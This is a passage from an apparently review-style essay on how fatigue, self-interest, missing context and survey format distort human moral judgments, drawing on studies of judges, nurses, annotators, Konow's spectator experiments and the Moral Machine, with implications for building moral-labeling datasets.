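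He estimates that the timing of breaks accounts for a drop of 15 to 45 points, which leaves part of the decline unexplained. The real rate began at 65 percent and was high even in the first session of the day, when there were few postponed cases to raise it. Some of the remaining decline may come from the order of cases and some from tired judges. Researchers can't determine this from the original data because the people who supplied the data did not allow Danziger and colleagues to share it.

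A labeling project could produce the same illusion. If annotators may stop whenever they like and tend to stop when a long case appears, the verdicts more common in long cases will be rare at the end of sessions. A manager who plotted verdicts against position in the session would see a trend even if nobody's judgment had changed.

### Bail hearings and telephone nurses

Later studies with better data found much smaller effects. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined hearings where judges in a large city decided whether to release defendants before trial. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and before dinner, even after the researchers adjusted for many features of the cases. If food and rest restore a judge's powers, the rates should have recovered after the meal, but they did not. Neither the hour nor the break appeared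 to affect how often judges agreed with the bail that prosecutors requested.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from "wait" to "immediately". They fixed their hypotheses and methods with the journal before they had access to the data. The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, because that is the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of call.

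The morning and afternoon shifts overlap, which gave the researchers something close to an experiment. Nurses on both shifts answered calls from the same queue, and callers could not choose between them. During the overlap, nurses on the morning shift had already worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four.

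The tired nurses' urgency ratings were higher by 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.07 of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The 95 percent interval ran from almost zero to 0.10 standard deviations. Comparisons of calls just before and just after a break showed no sign of the predicted effects either. For each of the four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

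In the same calls, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of callers around eight in the morning and 19.3 percent around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different people call at different hours, for example when ordinary clinics have closed. A less careful analysis would have attributed the difference to decision fatigue, the supposed decline in judgment after many decisions.

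Unlike the dilemma studies, the nurse study also offers some evidence on erratic judgment. If tired nurses slipped more often, we would expect them to depart more often from their usual rating for that type of call. But at the end of the morning shift, they gave their usual rating slightly more often than their fresh colleagues did. They gave it about half the time, and the margin of error allows for a drop of only one or two percentage points. It would be quite a coincidence if more slips and a greater reliance on habit had cancelled each other out.

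This result may not apply directly to annotators. Nurses have professional training, a patient on the phone, and software that helps them assess symptoms. An annotator reading her two-hundredth case of the day has none of these and may care much less. The researchers also inferred tiredness from hours worked rather than measuring it. They had no record of which ratings were correct, so they could not rule out mistakes by tired nurses that left both the average rating and the nurses' habits unchanged.

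### Decline during labeling projects

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on a small project in South Africa that tracked its annotators over time. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. These labels describe a tweet's tone and are not moral judgments. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets each.

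Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, that means two students agreed on about 94 percent of tweets at the start and 68 percent at the end. The overall kappa of 0.76 does not show this decline.

The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the project went on, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Runs of similar length can also arise by chance, which weakens this evidence. If the dataset's final labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6. If a student gave 50 percent of one label, 45 percent of another and 5 percent of a third, also in random order, it would be 1.8. The longer runs could therefore mean that the later tweets were more alike, or that the students had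 come to use fewer labels.

Speed did not explain the decline in agreement. The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. They were also no faster on the tweets they disagreed about.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, which coincided with assignment deadlines and preparation for the end of the semester, so the effects of the gap, the workload and boredom are hard to separate. A kappa as high as 0.98 also raises the possibility that the students sat together and talked, which the software could not prevent even though it hid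 their labels from each other.

Labeling hate speech is closer to moral judgment. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 Prolific workers to judge up to 50 tweets each. Some judged all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, while others did so in the opposite order. Workers called 59.0 percent of tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness first and 54.4 percent when they judged it second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5 and 31.8 percent. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round. But the workers were also rereading the same tweets, and someone who has just called a tweet hateful may see less need to call it offensive as well.

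The design of the form made a larger difference to the hate speech labels. When workers saw both questions on one screen, they marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech, nearly seven percentage points below the highest figure.

An annotator's verdict can also depend on the case she has just read. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that one item influenced the label of the next, sometimes making workers more likely to repeat a label and sometimes less. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgments change with the order of the items. A project can easily reduce this problem by showing each annotator the cases in a different random order, so that the influence of the previous case mostly averages out across annotators. If everyone sees the same order, the influence becomes a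 shared bias.

Measurements of annotators' moods are even rarer. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes software that would consider annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning labeling tasks. The researchers had to test it on simulated annotators. They generated moods partly at random, and in one illustration they assumed, rather than measured, a 2 percent drop in performance each time an annotator passes a fatigue threshold.

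### Moral labeling over a full day

In both the laboratory experiments and the work records, hurry, tiredness and passing moods did not push most judges strongly in one direction. In each, a striking early result shrank when other researchers gathered more data or looked for a more ordinary explanation. This is fairly good news for a labeling project, because no amount of averaging would remove a bias that most annotators shared. The evidence on random error is less reassuring. Very short deadlines made people punish more indiscriminately, and agreement among the three students fell steeply over two months.

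None of these studies followed people who judged moral cases for a whole working day, or for weeks. The dilemma experiments typically used a handful of cases. The judges and nurses made decisions all day, but they were trained and their decisions had real consequences. The workers who built Social Chemistry 101 each supplied about 2,700 sets of ratings, far more than any participant gave in the experiments.

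A project could fill this gap with its own annotators by hiding some repeated cases in their normal workload. Each annotator would judge some of these cases on two mornings and others on two late afternoons, with the cases assigned at random. Suppose response stability on hard cases is 86 percent in the morning, as in the kidney studies, and 80 percent in the afternoon. The two answers to a repeated case would then differ about 24 percent of the time in the morning and 32 percent in the afternoon. With 500 repeated cases at each time of day, the project would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would require about 100 annotators with ten repeated cases each.

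## Experiments on self-interest and impartiality

An alert annotator with plenty of time can still favor the verdict that benefits her. To test for this, researchers ask participants to judge the same act, arrange for only some of them to gain from it, and compare the two groups' verdicts.

### Leniency toward profitable cheating

*Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) reports three experiments in which people saw someone break a rule or cheat for gain. Observers considered this immoral, but much less so when they profited from it. In two of the experiments, with 40 people each, the correlations between profiting and judging leniently were 0.39 and 0.26 (standardized differences, d, of about 0.85 and 0.54). The replications are important because, with only 40 people, a correlation of 0.26 could be due to chance (p is about 0.10).

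Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2016), in *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust*, repeated one of these experiments with 113 students. Each watched by webcam as another student, secretly working with the researchers, solved ten sums she was supposed to do unaided. In half the sessions, she used the calculator on her phone. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, either for her alone or for the observer as well. On a seven-point scale of honesty and fairness, observers who had profited gave the cheater 5.70 on average, and those who had not gave her 4.34. Honest students averaged 6.69, so observers who profited still marked the cheater down, but by less.

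Some of this leniency may not be bias, because a cheater who also earns money for someone else is arguably less selfish. Bocian and colleagues acknowledge that observers may have seen her motives differently. Comparing cheating that benefits the observer with cheating that benefits a stranger would have been a cleaner test.

In the third experiment in the original series, a university librarian either waived or imposed students' fines for overdue books. *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) reports that students whose fines she waived rated her conduct 6.22 out of 7, while students who had to pay rated it 5.30. But the two groups judged different acts, and someone with no fine to pay might also prefer the lenient librarian.

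Larger experiments have found smaller effects. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports five studies with paid Prolific workers in the United States.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain | Same act in both groups? | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bocian and Wojciszke, library fines | 40 | Real | No | 1.0 |
| Bocian and Wojciszke, other two experiments | 40 each | Real | Yes | 0.85 and 0.54 |
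| Bocian and colleagues, calculator | 55 | Real | Yes | 0.79 |
| Lu and colleagues, Study 1, without a warning | About 340 | Real | No | 0.30 |
| Lu and colleagues, Study 2 | 967 | Real | No | 0.14 |
| Lu and colleagues, Studies 3 to 5 | 628 to 644 each | Imagined | Yes | 0.25 to 0.39 |

The early samples were small enough to exaggerate the effect, but the setting may matter too. Bocian and Wojciszke found that people were lenient because they had come to like the person who benefited them, not because they were in a better mood. The bias disappeared when the researchers first made people dislike the wrongdoer. People presumably come to like a librarian they meet in person more easily than a stranger described on a screen.

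Observers in the calculator experiment could also send the other student up to 10 zlotys (about $3), which the researchers tripled, and she then decided how much to give back. Observers sent 7.5 zlotys on average to a cheater who had earned them money and 5.5 to one who had not. Bocian and colleagues conclude that cheating does not undermine trust when the observer profits. That goes too far, because observers who profited still sent the cheater about one zloty less than they sent an honest student. Observers who did not profit sent the cheater 2.4 zlotys less, and the researchers do not report that the two drops differed significantly.

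People do not seem to predict this bias. Bocian and Wojciszke asked 44 other students to imagine the library scene and predict how they would rate the librarian. They predicted 5.07 for a librarian who waived the fine and 6.11 for one who imposed it, the opposite order from the actual ratings. Asking annotators whether their interests affected their verdicts is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

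### More thought, warnings and accountability

In *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) report six preregistered experiments with 1,680 people, some of whom made their judgments under time pressure or while doing a second task. The bias appeared reliably, but limiting people's mental resources did not consistently make it stronger, as it should have if people normally correct the bias on reflection. Giving annotators more time may therefore do little to reduce it.

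Lu and colleagues tried warning people instead. In Study 1, 688 Prolific workers typed tongue twisters and were told that they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another worker. A "decider" then took money from both workers' bonuses. The fair decider took 75 pence from the participant and 25 from the more accurate worker, and the unfair one did the opposite. Both the decider and the other worker were fictitious.

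Workers who were not warned about self-interest bias rated the unfair decider, who favored them, at 4.35 out of 7 and the fair one at 3.88. Workers who first read about the bias and were told to judge by norms such as fairness rated the unfair decider at 4.06 and the fair one at 4.32, a difference that could be due to chance.

Warned workers rated a fair decider about the same as an unfair one. Lu and colleagues say that the warning eliminated the bias, but an ideal judge would presumably rate the fair decider clearly higher. The study had no group with nothing at stake, so we can't tell how far the warned workers still were from an impartial verdict.

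The warning also did not reduce the bias in Study 5, where 641 workers read about people who cheated in exams, took bribes or copied software. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because every act in Study 5 was wrong, whereas Study 1 compared an unfair act with a fair one. The study may also have been too small. By a rough calculation, if the bias is 0.3 standard deviations and a warning removes it completely, a study of this size has only about an even chance of detecting the change.

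Accountability, or having to justify a verdict to someone, did not remove the bias in any of the four studies that tested it. In Study 2, workers knew they would explain their ratings in writing. In the later studies, the researchers told them to expect a recorded interview. Everyone in Study 4 got this message, and the bias was still 0.25 standard deviations. A partial effect is harder to rule out, because workers in Study 3 who had heard nothing about an interview also expected, to some extent, to explain themselves. They averaged 4.61 out of 7 on that question, compared with 5.50 for those told about the interview.

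These results were a surprise because accountability had weakened the liking bias, the tendency to judge people we like more favorably. In an earlier experiment at a Polish university, 376 people made faces at a woman on what they thought was a live video call, and she copied the expressions of half of them. Those she copied liked her more and rated her moral character 0.72 points higher on a seven-point scale than the others did. Among people who expected an interview about their impressions, the gap was only 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers said the bias was eliminated, but the data fit equally well with a reduction of about two thirds.

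Lu and colleagues suspect that Prolific workers feel too anonymous to worry about justifying themselves. Self-interest may also be easier to defend than liking. Someone who keeps more of her bonus can argue that the split was fair, but nobody would argue that a woman is honest because she smiled back. In Study 2, workers who benefited from the unfair split considered it fairer than the other workers considered the fair split. If this explanation is right, asking annotators for reasons will reduce bias from liking more than bias from self-interest.

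Relevant facts may also reduce these biases. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports that morally relevant information about a person can limit or even remove the effect of liking. An earlier review, *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements*, concluded instead that such biases persist even when people have this information.

### Konow's stakeholders and spectators

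The economist James Konow tested whether facts reduce self-interest bias. His experiments compare stakeholders, who gain or lose by the outcome, with spectators, who do not. In *The Moral High Ground* (Konow 2008), 1,383 students at an American university read up to six cases and chose an amount in each. In one case, they decided how much of its waste, from 0 to 100 percent, a pulp mill should have to stop putting into a river. Some stakeholders imagined living near the river, and others imagined commuting to a job at the mill. Spectators read that the mill was in another part of the country. Everyone had to say what *should* happen, not what they would prefer.

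The other cases concerned damages after a road accident, a hospital's budget, pay for work, support for a needy student, and investment in declining industries. Konow also varied the information students received. Some read only the basic case, while others also read relevant facts, irrelevant facts or both. In the mill case, the relevant facts described how different reductions would affect residents and workers, and the irrelevant facts described the positions of the labor union and the homeowners' association.

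Konow measures stakeholder bias as the average answer of people who gain from a high number minus the average answer of people who gain from a low one. If a mill's neighbors answer 65 percent on average and its workers answer 50, the bias is 15 points. He calls spectators unbiased if their average lies between those of the two groups.

With only the basic facts, the stakeholder bias averaged 14.6 points across the six cases. Adding the relevant facts reduced it to 2.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. With irrelevant facts, it was between 8 and 9 points, whether or not students also had the relevant ones. The union's position may have given students who imagined being mill workers a reason to favor their own side, but Konow did not test why irrelevant facts had this effect.

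In the basic version of all six cases, the spectators' average fell between the averages of the two opposing groups of stakeholders. If the roles had made no difference, each of the three groups would have been equally likely to land in the middle, and the chance of the spectators doing so in all six cases would have been about 1 in 729. So the spectators were less partial than the stakeholders on either side.

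But an answer in the middle can still be wrong. Suppose the waste also harms a town 50 miles downstream that the case doesn't mention. Neighbors, workers and spectators would all ask for too small a reduction, and the spectators' answer would still be in the middle. Konow's measure can detect bias from opposing interests, but not an error that all three groups share.

Konow's definition of relevance raises a similar problem. A fact counts as relevant if it shifts the spectators' average by an amount that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. It counts as irrelevant if adding it to the relevant facts causes no detectable shift. Konow revised some passages until they met these standards. He argues that the method isn't circular because he used spectators' averages to classify the facts and then tested other things, such as the gap between stakeholders. That is a fair reply,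 but the definition still picks out facts that influence people's judgments, whether or not they should. If spectators changed their answer on learning a victim's race, race would count as relevant.

### Agreement among spectators

Konow's other sign of impartiality is that spectators agree more as they learn more. *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Konow 2006) assumes that spectators share the same basic values and disagree partly because they guess differently about missing facts. If so, giving them the facts should bring their answers closer together. In the 2008 experiment, the relevant facts reduced the variance of spectators' answers by about 45 percent.

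This result counts against the idea that more information just gives people more material for their prejudices. It is weaker evidence of impartiality, because people who share a mistaken outlook would also converge. Ben-Moshe's slaveholders might agree closely about how to divide a plantation's profits once they had seen the accounts. Konow accepts that consensus is suspect if it comes from pressure or false consciousness, so he requires both agreement and an answer that falls between those of the opposing sides. The slaveholders could meet both conditions if the only stakeholders consulted were other slaveholders.

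Informed spectators were also still far from complete agreement. The variance fell from 662 to 365, so the standard deviation fell from about 26 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. If answers followed a bell curve, roughly a third of informed spectators would still be more than 19 points from the average. The spectators may have disagreed because they guessed differently about other missing facts or because they had different values, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

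Comparing spectators from different backgrounds is one way to look for a shared outlook. In *Equity versus Equality*, Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020) had people divide money after a task. Spectators favored shares in proportion to each person's contribution, while stakeholders chose something between proportional and equal shares. Stakeholders who had met and talked with the recipient divided the money even more equally. The pattern held across the groups of participants and a measure of culture, which makes a purely local outlook less likely, but this comparison would not reveal an outlook that all the groups shared.

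Experiments with real money can also show how spectators differ from people who have been treated well or badly themselves. In *Social Preferences and Moral Biases* (Croson and Konow 2009), one player could divide $10 with another. Then either the recipient or a spectator divided another $20 between the same two players. The spectator was paid $20 whatever she decided. Recipients punished meanness more and rewarded generosity less than spectators did, but spectators also punished more than they rewarded. On Konow's approach, this imbalance is part of people's impartial morality, although it could equally be a bias that doesn't depend on having a stake.

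### Veils of ignorance and driverless cars

Another way to make people impartial is to ask them to ignore who they are. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in it. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups voted on how to redistribute income before learning their own income class. Konow notes that the results mostly contradicted Rawls's prediction that people would choose to protect the worst off.

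Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman applied the veil to individual cases in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), which reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then judged an ordinary version of the same case. They were more likely than the others to choose the option that helped the most people in the footbridge dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about driverless cars and a real choice between charities.

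The veil may not make people better judges of these cases. In the footbridge dilemma, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people involved has a five in six chance of surviving if the stranger is pushed, and a one in six chance if he isn't. A self-interested person behind the veil would therefore want him pushed. But someone who refuses to push because that would use the stranger as a tool isn't favoring anyone, so if the veil changes her verdict, it hasn't corrected a bias.

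The veil can also turn a question about fairness into one about risk. Konow gives the example of a person who believes in equality but likes to gamble. She would redistribute a lot of income as a spectator, but might redistribute less behind the veil because she would enjoy the chance of being rich. Konow also doubts that people in a laboratory can set aside what they know about their own lives. His spectators don't have to, because they have nothing to gain.

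In surveys about driverless cars, people's judgments depended on whether they answered as outsiders or as customers. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six surveys on Mechanical Turk. In one, 76 percent of participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People also wanted others to buy cars that would make this sacrifice, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers regardless of the harm to others.

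They may have judged impartially and then declined to live by the verdict, as people do when they approve of a tax and hope not to pay it, so this does not show that self-interest distorted their moral judgment. But it does mean the wording of a labeling task matters. Asking annotators which car they would choose invites them to answer as customers. In MM-SCALE, Park and colleagues instead ask how morally acceptable an action is, which invites a moral verdict.

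### What annotators stand to gain

Most annotators are close to Croson and Konow's spectators, because they get a set fee and the outcome of the case does not affect them. Payment by the task doesn't usually favor one verdict over another, but it would if clients rejected unusual answers. An annotator worried about her approval rating would then gain by guessing what the majority will say, even if she disagrees. None of these experiments measured how often this happens.

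People with nothing to gain personally may still favor their own side. Konow warns that spectators can identify with one of the parties, and experiments have found evidence of group loyalty. *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments* (Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek, 2024) found that people's judgments of hypocrites tended to favor their own interests or their group's. *Collective narcissism can warp your moral judgments according to new psychology research* (Dolan, 2021) reports on four studies of how people judged acts that benefited their own group. Bias toward the group was strongest in people high in collective narcissism, who believe their group is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it.

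The effect of self-interest on a majority label depends on how many annotators share the same interest. Suppose ratings of a case follow a bell curve and half of people call the act acceptable. Suppose also that having a stake in the act shifts a person's rating toward acceptable by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the larger experiments. If one annotator in ten has a stake, the share who call the act acceptable rises from 50 to about 51 percent. If all of them do, it rises to 62 percent. If equal numbers gain and lose from the act, the shifts roughly cancel out.

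The cases to worry about are therefore those that affect nearly everyone in the pool in the same way. One example is whether a client may refuse to pay for careless work on an online task, since every crowdworker has an interest in the answer.

Lu and colleagues measured self-interest bias in Prolific workers, the same kind of people who label many datasets, but they created the stakes themselves. None of these researchers counted how many cases in a real moral dataset touch on annotators' interests, or compared the labels of annotators with and without a stake. Comparing labels by age or country would not show whether self-interest biased them, because groups also differ in experience and values. Konow's design would be more informative for the case of the careless online worker. Researchers could put the question to crowdworkers, clients who hire them, and people who are neither, and measure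 how much their answers differ.

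## Experiments on how much the judge knows about the case

A judge with nothing to gain can still get a case wrong because she doesn't know enough about it. Most people would say that taking a friend's car without asking is wrong. If they learned that the friend had collapsed and needed to get to a hospital, most would change their minds. If they then learned that an ambulance was already at the door, many would go back to saying it was wrong. Each verdict was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and none came from carelessness or bias.

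An ideal judge would know about the collapse and the ambulance from the start, but annotators know only what is in the case description. Researchers can therefore add facts to a description and measure how much the verdicts change.

### Circumstances that change a verdict

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had language models write circumstances that would make each of 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101 more or less acceptable. For example, setting a fire is fine at a barbecue and worse in a field of dry grass. When people checked the final model's output, they judged that 71 percent of the circumstances changed the action's acceptability in the intended direction. A second score, which counts a slight change as half, was 0.56. The two scores imply that about 41 percent of the circumstances made a significant difference and 30 percent a slight one.

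Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, had already trained a program to find the questions most worth asking about a case. If someone offers a cup of coffee, it helps to ask who got it, because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler. Asking when it happened rarely helps. For each question, the program makes up one answer that supports the usual verdict and one that undermines it, then runs Delphi, the moral-verdict program from 2021, on both versions of the case. The reward for a question during training is

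r = JSD(P₁ ‖ P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities Delphi assigns to "bad", "ok" and "good" in the two versions. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if the answer makes no difference to Delphi.

The researchers then showed crowdworkers the program's questions, leaving out any that earlier raters had found irrelevant or uninformative. The workers judged each situation and said whether they could think of an answer that would reverse their verdict. They could think of one for 47 percent of the questions. Simply asking "why" about every situation did nearly as well, at 41 percent. The workers only imagined these answers, and an imaginative person can excuse almost anything, so the figures don't measure how often the real facts would have changed a verdict.

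People also differ in what they want to know. Pyatkin and colleagues had five workers write a question about each of 6,425 situations, and more than one worker wrote exactly the same question in only 10 percent of situations. This figure exaggerates the variety, since workers can ask for the same information in different words. For "tipping people decently", three of the five workers asked about the service, but another asked whether the person could afford to tip.

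Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, measured how people judge the same act in different circumstances. They wrote 50 versions of each of six acts, including stealing, euthanasia and lying for one's own benefit, and 101 people answered "blame", "neutral" or "support". When a farmer shot a stranger walking toward his barn late at night, 59 percent of respondents supported him and 18 percent blamed him. Respondents tended to support euthanasia when the patient had explicitly consented. Only about 17 people judged each version, so the result for any single version is rough. The 59 percent, for example, is compatible with a true figure from about 36 to 78 percent.

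To see individuals change their minds, researchers have to question the same people before and after they learn something. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020) did this with 313 people. Participants saw how much of $10 one player gave another and rated the act from bad to good. They then learned how much the recipient had given someone else in an earlier round, and rated the act again. For example, giving $2 may look mean until participants learn that the recipient had given only $1.

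Most participants started from a general standard, such as equal shares, and switched to one that took the recipient's conduct into account. A substantial minority held off condemning low offers until they had the context, which seems sensible when they could not yet answer the question. But a rating in the middle of the scale can mean either "I can't tell yet" or "this was neither good nor bad", and the two would look the same in a dataset.

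Andrejević and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments in which people reconsidered a case without learning anything new and reversed their verdicts in only 1.2 to 4.8 percent of trials. People also rarely changed their verdicts when they read opposing reasons that mostly repeated information already in the case. The reversal rates are lower than the 14 percent that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found after a week, probably in part because people could still remember their first answers.

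### Vivid details and family ties

Some added details change people's verdicts while barely changing the facts of the case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 132 people 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Each person saw either the basic version of a dilemma or one of up to three altered versions.

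| Change to the dilemma | Increase in choices to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule | 8.3 points |
| Describing the suffering vividly, for example with "terrified screams" | 10.5 points |
| Replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family | 12.2 points |

Firth's ideal judge would need neither of the first two changes, because she already knows the consequences and pictures them vividly. The changes may give readers some of what she has, but the resulting shifts in judgment may not be corrections, since the vivid descriptions covered only the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. She would picture the gang leader's death just as clearly, so a reader who is given a vivid description of only the hostages' suffering may have moved further from her.

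The third change, which makes the hostages the decision-maker's children, is even harder to classify. Many philosophers think people owe more to their own families, so this may be a relevant fact. But the dilemmas ask what "I" would do, which invites participants to imagine their own children and so to judge as stakeholders. A dilemma about someone else's family would come closer to separating the effect of knowing this fact from the effect of having a stake.

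### Facts that readers fill in

Missing facts are hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests to AI models from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has more than one possible meaning, and a careful reader can see them all in the text. An underspecified request is clear but leaves out something needed to answer it, and nothing in the text marks the gap. A model can assume the missing fact without saying so and answer confidently. People do this too. In the invented kidney case, Ana assumed that patient B had ruined his kidneys by drinking.

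*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews in which twenty members of the public compared pairs of kidney patients and talked through their reasons. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their choice.

Several of the participants' reasons depended on facts that the profiles left out. The profiles gave the number of a patient's dependents but not their ages, and two participants thought dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. Another chose a patient who would gain ten years of life, imagining that this would give a child time to grow up, but that reason fails if the dependent was an elderly parent. Some participants worried about counting obesity against a patient because it might be caused by genetics or poverty, and the profiles did not give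 the cause.

Background facts also affected some participants' judgments. The interviewers had told everyone that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some participants used this figure to set a threshold, giving weight to waiting time only once a patient had waited about that long. Someone who did not know the figure would have had no reason to choose that threshold.

The researchers point out that a person who fills in the same missing detail differently on different days will decide inconsistently. Some of the instability in the repeated kidney choices may therefore come from incomplete descriptions. A project could test this by adding the dependents' ages to half of the repeated pairs and checking whether answers to those pairs become more stable.

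### Answers that the form leaves out

An annotator who notices that a case is missing information often has no way to record it. The Reddit forum that supplied cases for ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 lets readers answer "INFO" when they need more information, but researchers who use the forum's verdicts tend to discard these answers. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) removed them and kept 1.26 million comments with a firmer verdict. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) discarded them as containing "no moral subjectivity".

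That is reasonable for studying disagreement about right and wrong, but it is a poor way to approximate an ideal judge, because it removes people who saw that they didn't know enough and keeps those who judged anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the option when it asked AI models for verdicts, and reserved it for posts that never clarify "details that would determine the true judgment".

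A survey's format can also hide a view that people hold firmly. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, millions of people chose whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favor women over men, the young over the old, and people of high status over people of low status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced these preferences because users could not say that a person's sex or status should not matter.

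Researchers surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half got a form that made them choose which group a car should save, and the others got a form that also let them choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7 percent of people on the first form saved the women, and 97.9 percent on the second chose equal treatment. Because the researchers assigned the forms at random, we can infer that at least 85 percent of people would choose women on the first form and equality on the second. A dataset built from the first form would show a strong preference for saving women, even though almost everyone chooses equal treatment when it is available.

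In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, argue that the new third option had an unfair advantage because it only mentioned treating lives equally, while the first two told the car to "kill" one group. In a second survey, Bigman and Gray replaced the third option with one that did mention killing. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, though some of that drop may have come from the new participants, who were Mechanical Turk workers. Even so, 92.6 percent wanted cars to ignore sex, and 84.7 percent wanted them to ignore status.

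Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had moved sliders to show how much each characteristic should count. The midpoint meant equal treatment. It was the most common answer for sex, fitness and status but not for age, although about 80 percent of people in Bigman and Gray's first survey had wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally. The sliders started at a position estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have kept some people from moving them all the way to the middle.

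So the evidence that people want cars to ignore sex is strong, while their view on age depends on how researchers ask. Letting annotators answer "equal" or "not enough information" is easy, and would at least keep researchers from recording these answers as preferences. Annotators could also use these options to avoid hard cases, so a project might ask anyone who picks "not enough information" to name the fact they need.

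### Informed opinion and other people's verdicts

Political scientists have long tried to find out what the public would think if it knew more. In a deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In the first British deliberative poll, in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent.

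Larry Bartels studied the effect of information statistically, without bringing voters together. He compared well-informed and poorly informed voters of similar age, education, income and so on in American presidential elections, then estimated how everyone would have voted if they had behaved like the best-informed people similar to them. The average voter's chance of supporting a given candidate shifted by about 10 percentage points. Many of these shifts cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. In the terms used for annotators, ignorance produced both errors that averaged out and a smaller shared bias.

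Each method has an obvious weakness. Bartels had to assume that well-informed voters differ from similar but less informed ones only in what they know, but people who follow politics closely may also care about different things. People in a deliberative poll do learn, but they also spend a weekend finding out what everyone else thinks, and some may change their answers to fit in.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much other people's views alone can change moral judgments. In the experiment, 2,159 Prolific workers each judged two everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum. Some then saw how Reddit readers had split, how certain each side was, or both. Nobody saw an argument or any new facts about the case. Everyone then judged each conflict again.

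| What workers saw before judging again | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Became more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How readers had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column covers only people who were not already at the top of the confidence scale. Among workers who saw only how readers had split, 27.3 percent of those in the minority wavered or changed sides, compared with 7.9 percent of those in the majority.

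This need not be mere conformity. If most readers disagree with you, you may have missed something in the case, so it is reasonable to become less sure. An ideal judge would not need to know what other readers think, because she would have missed nothing. Chen and colleagues say their experiment shows only that people's judgments shifted, not that their verdicts improved.

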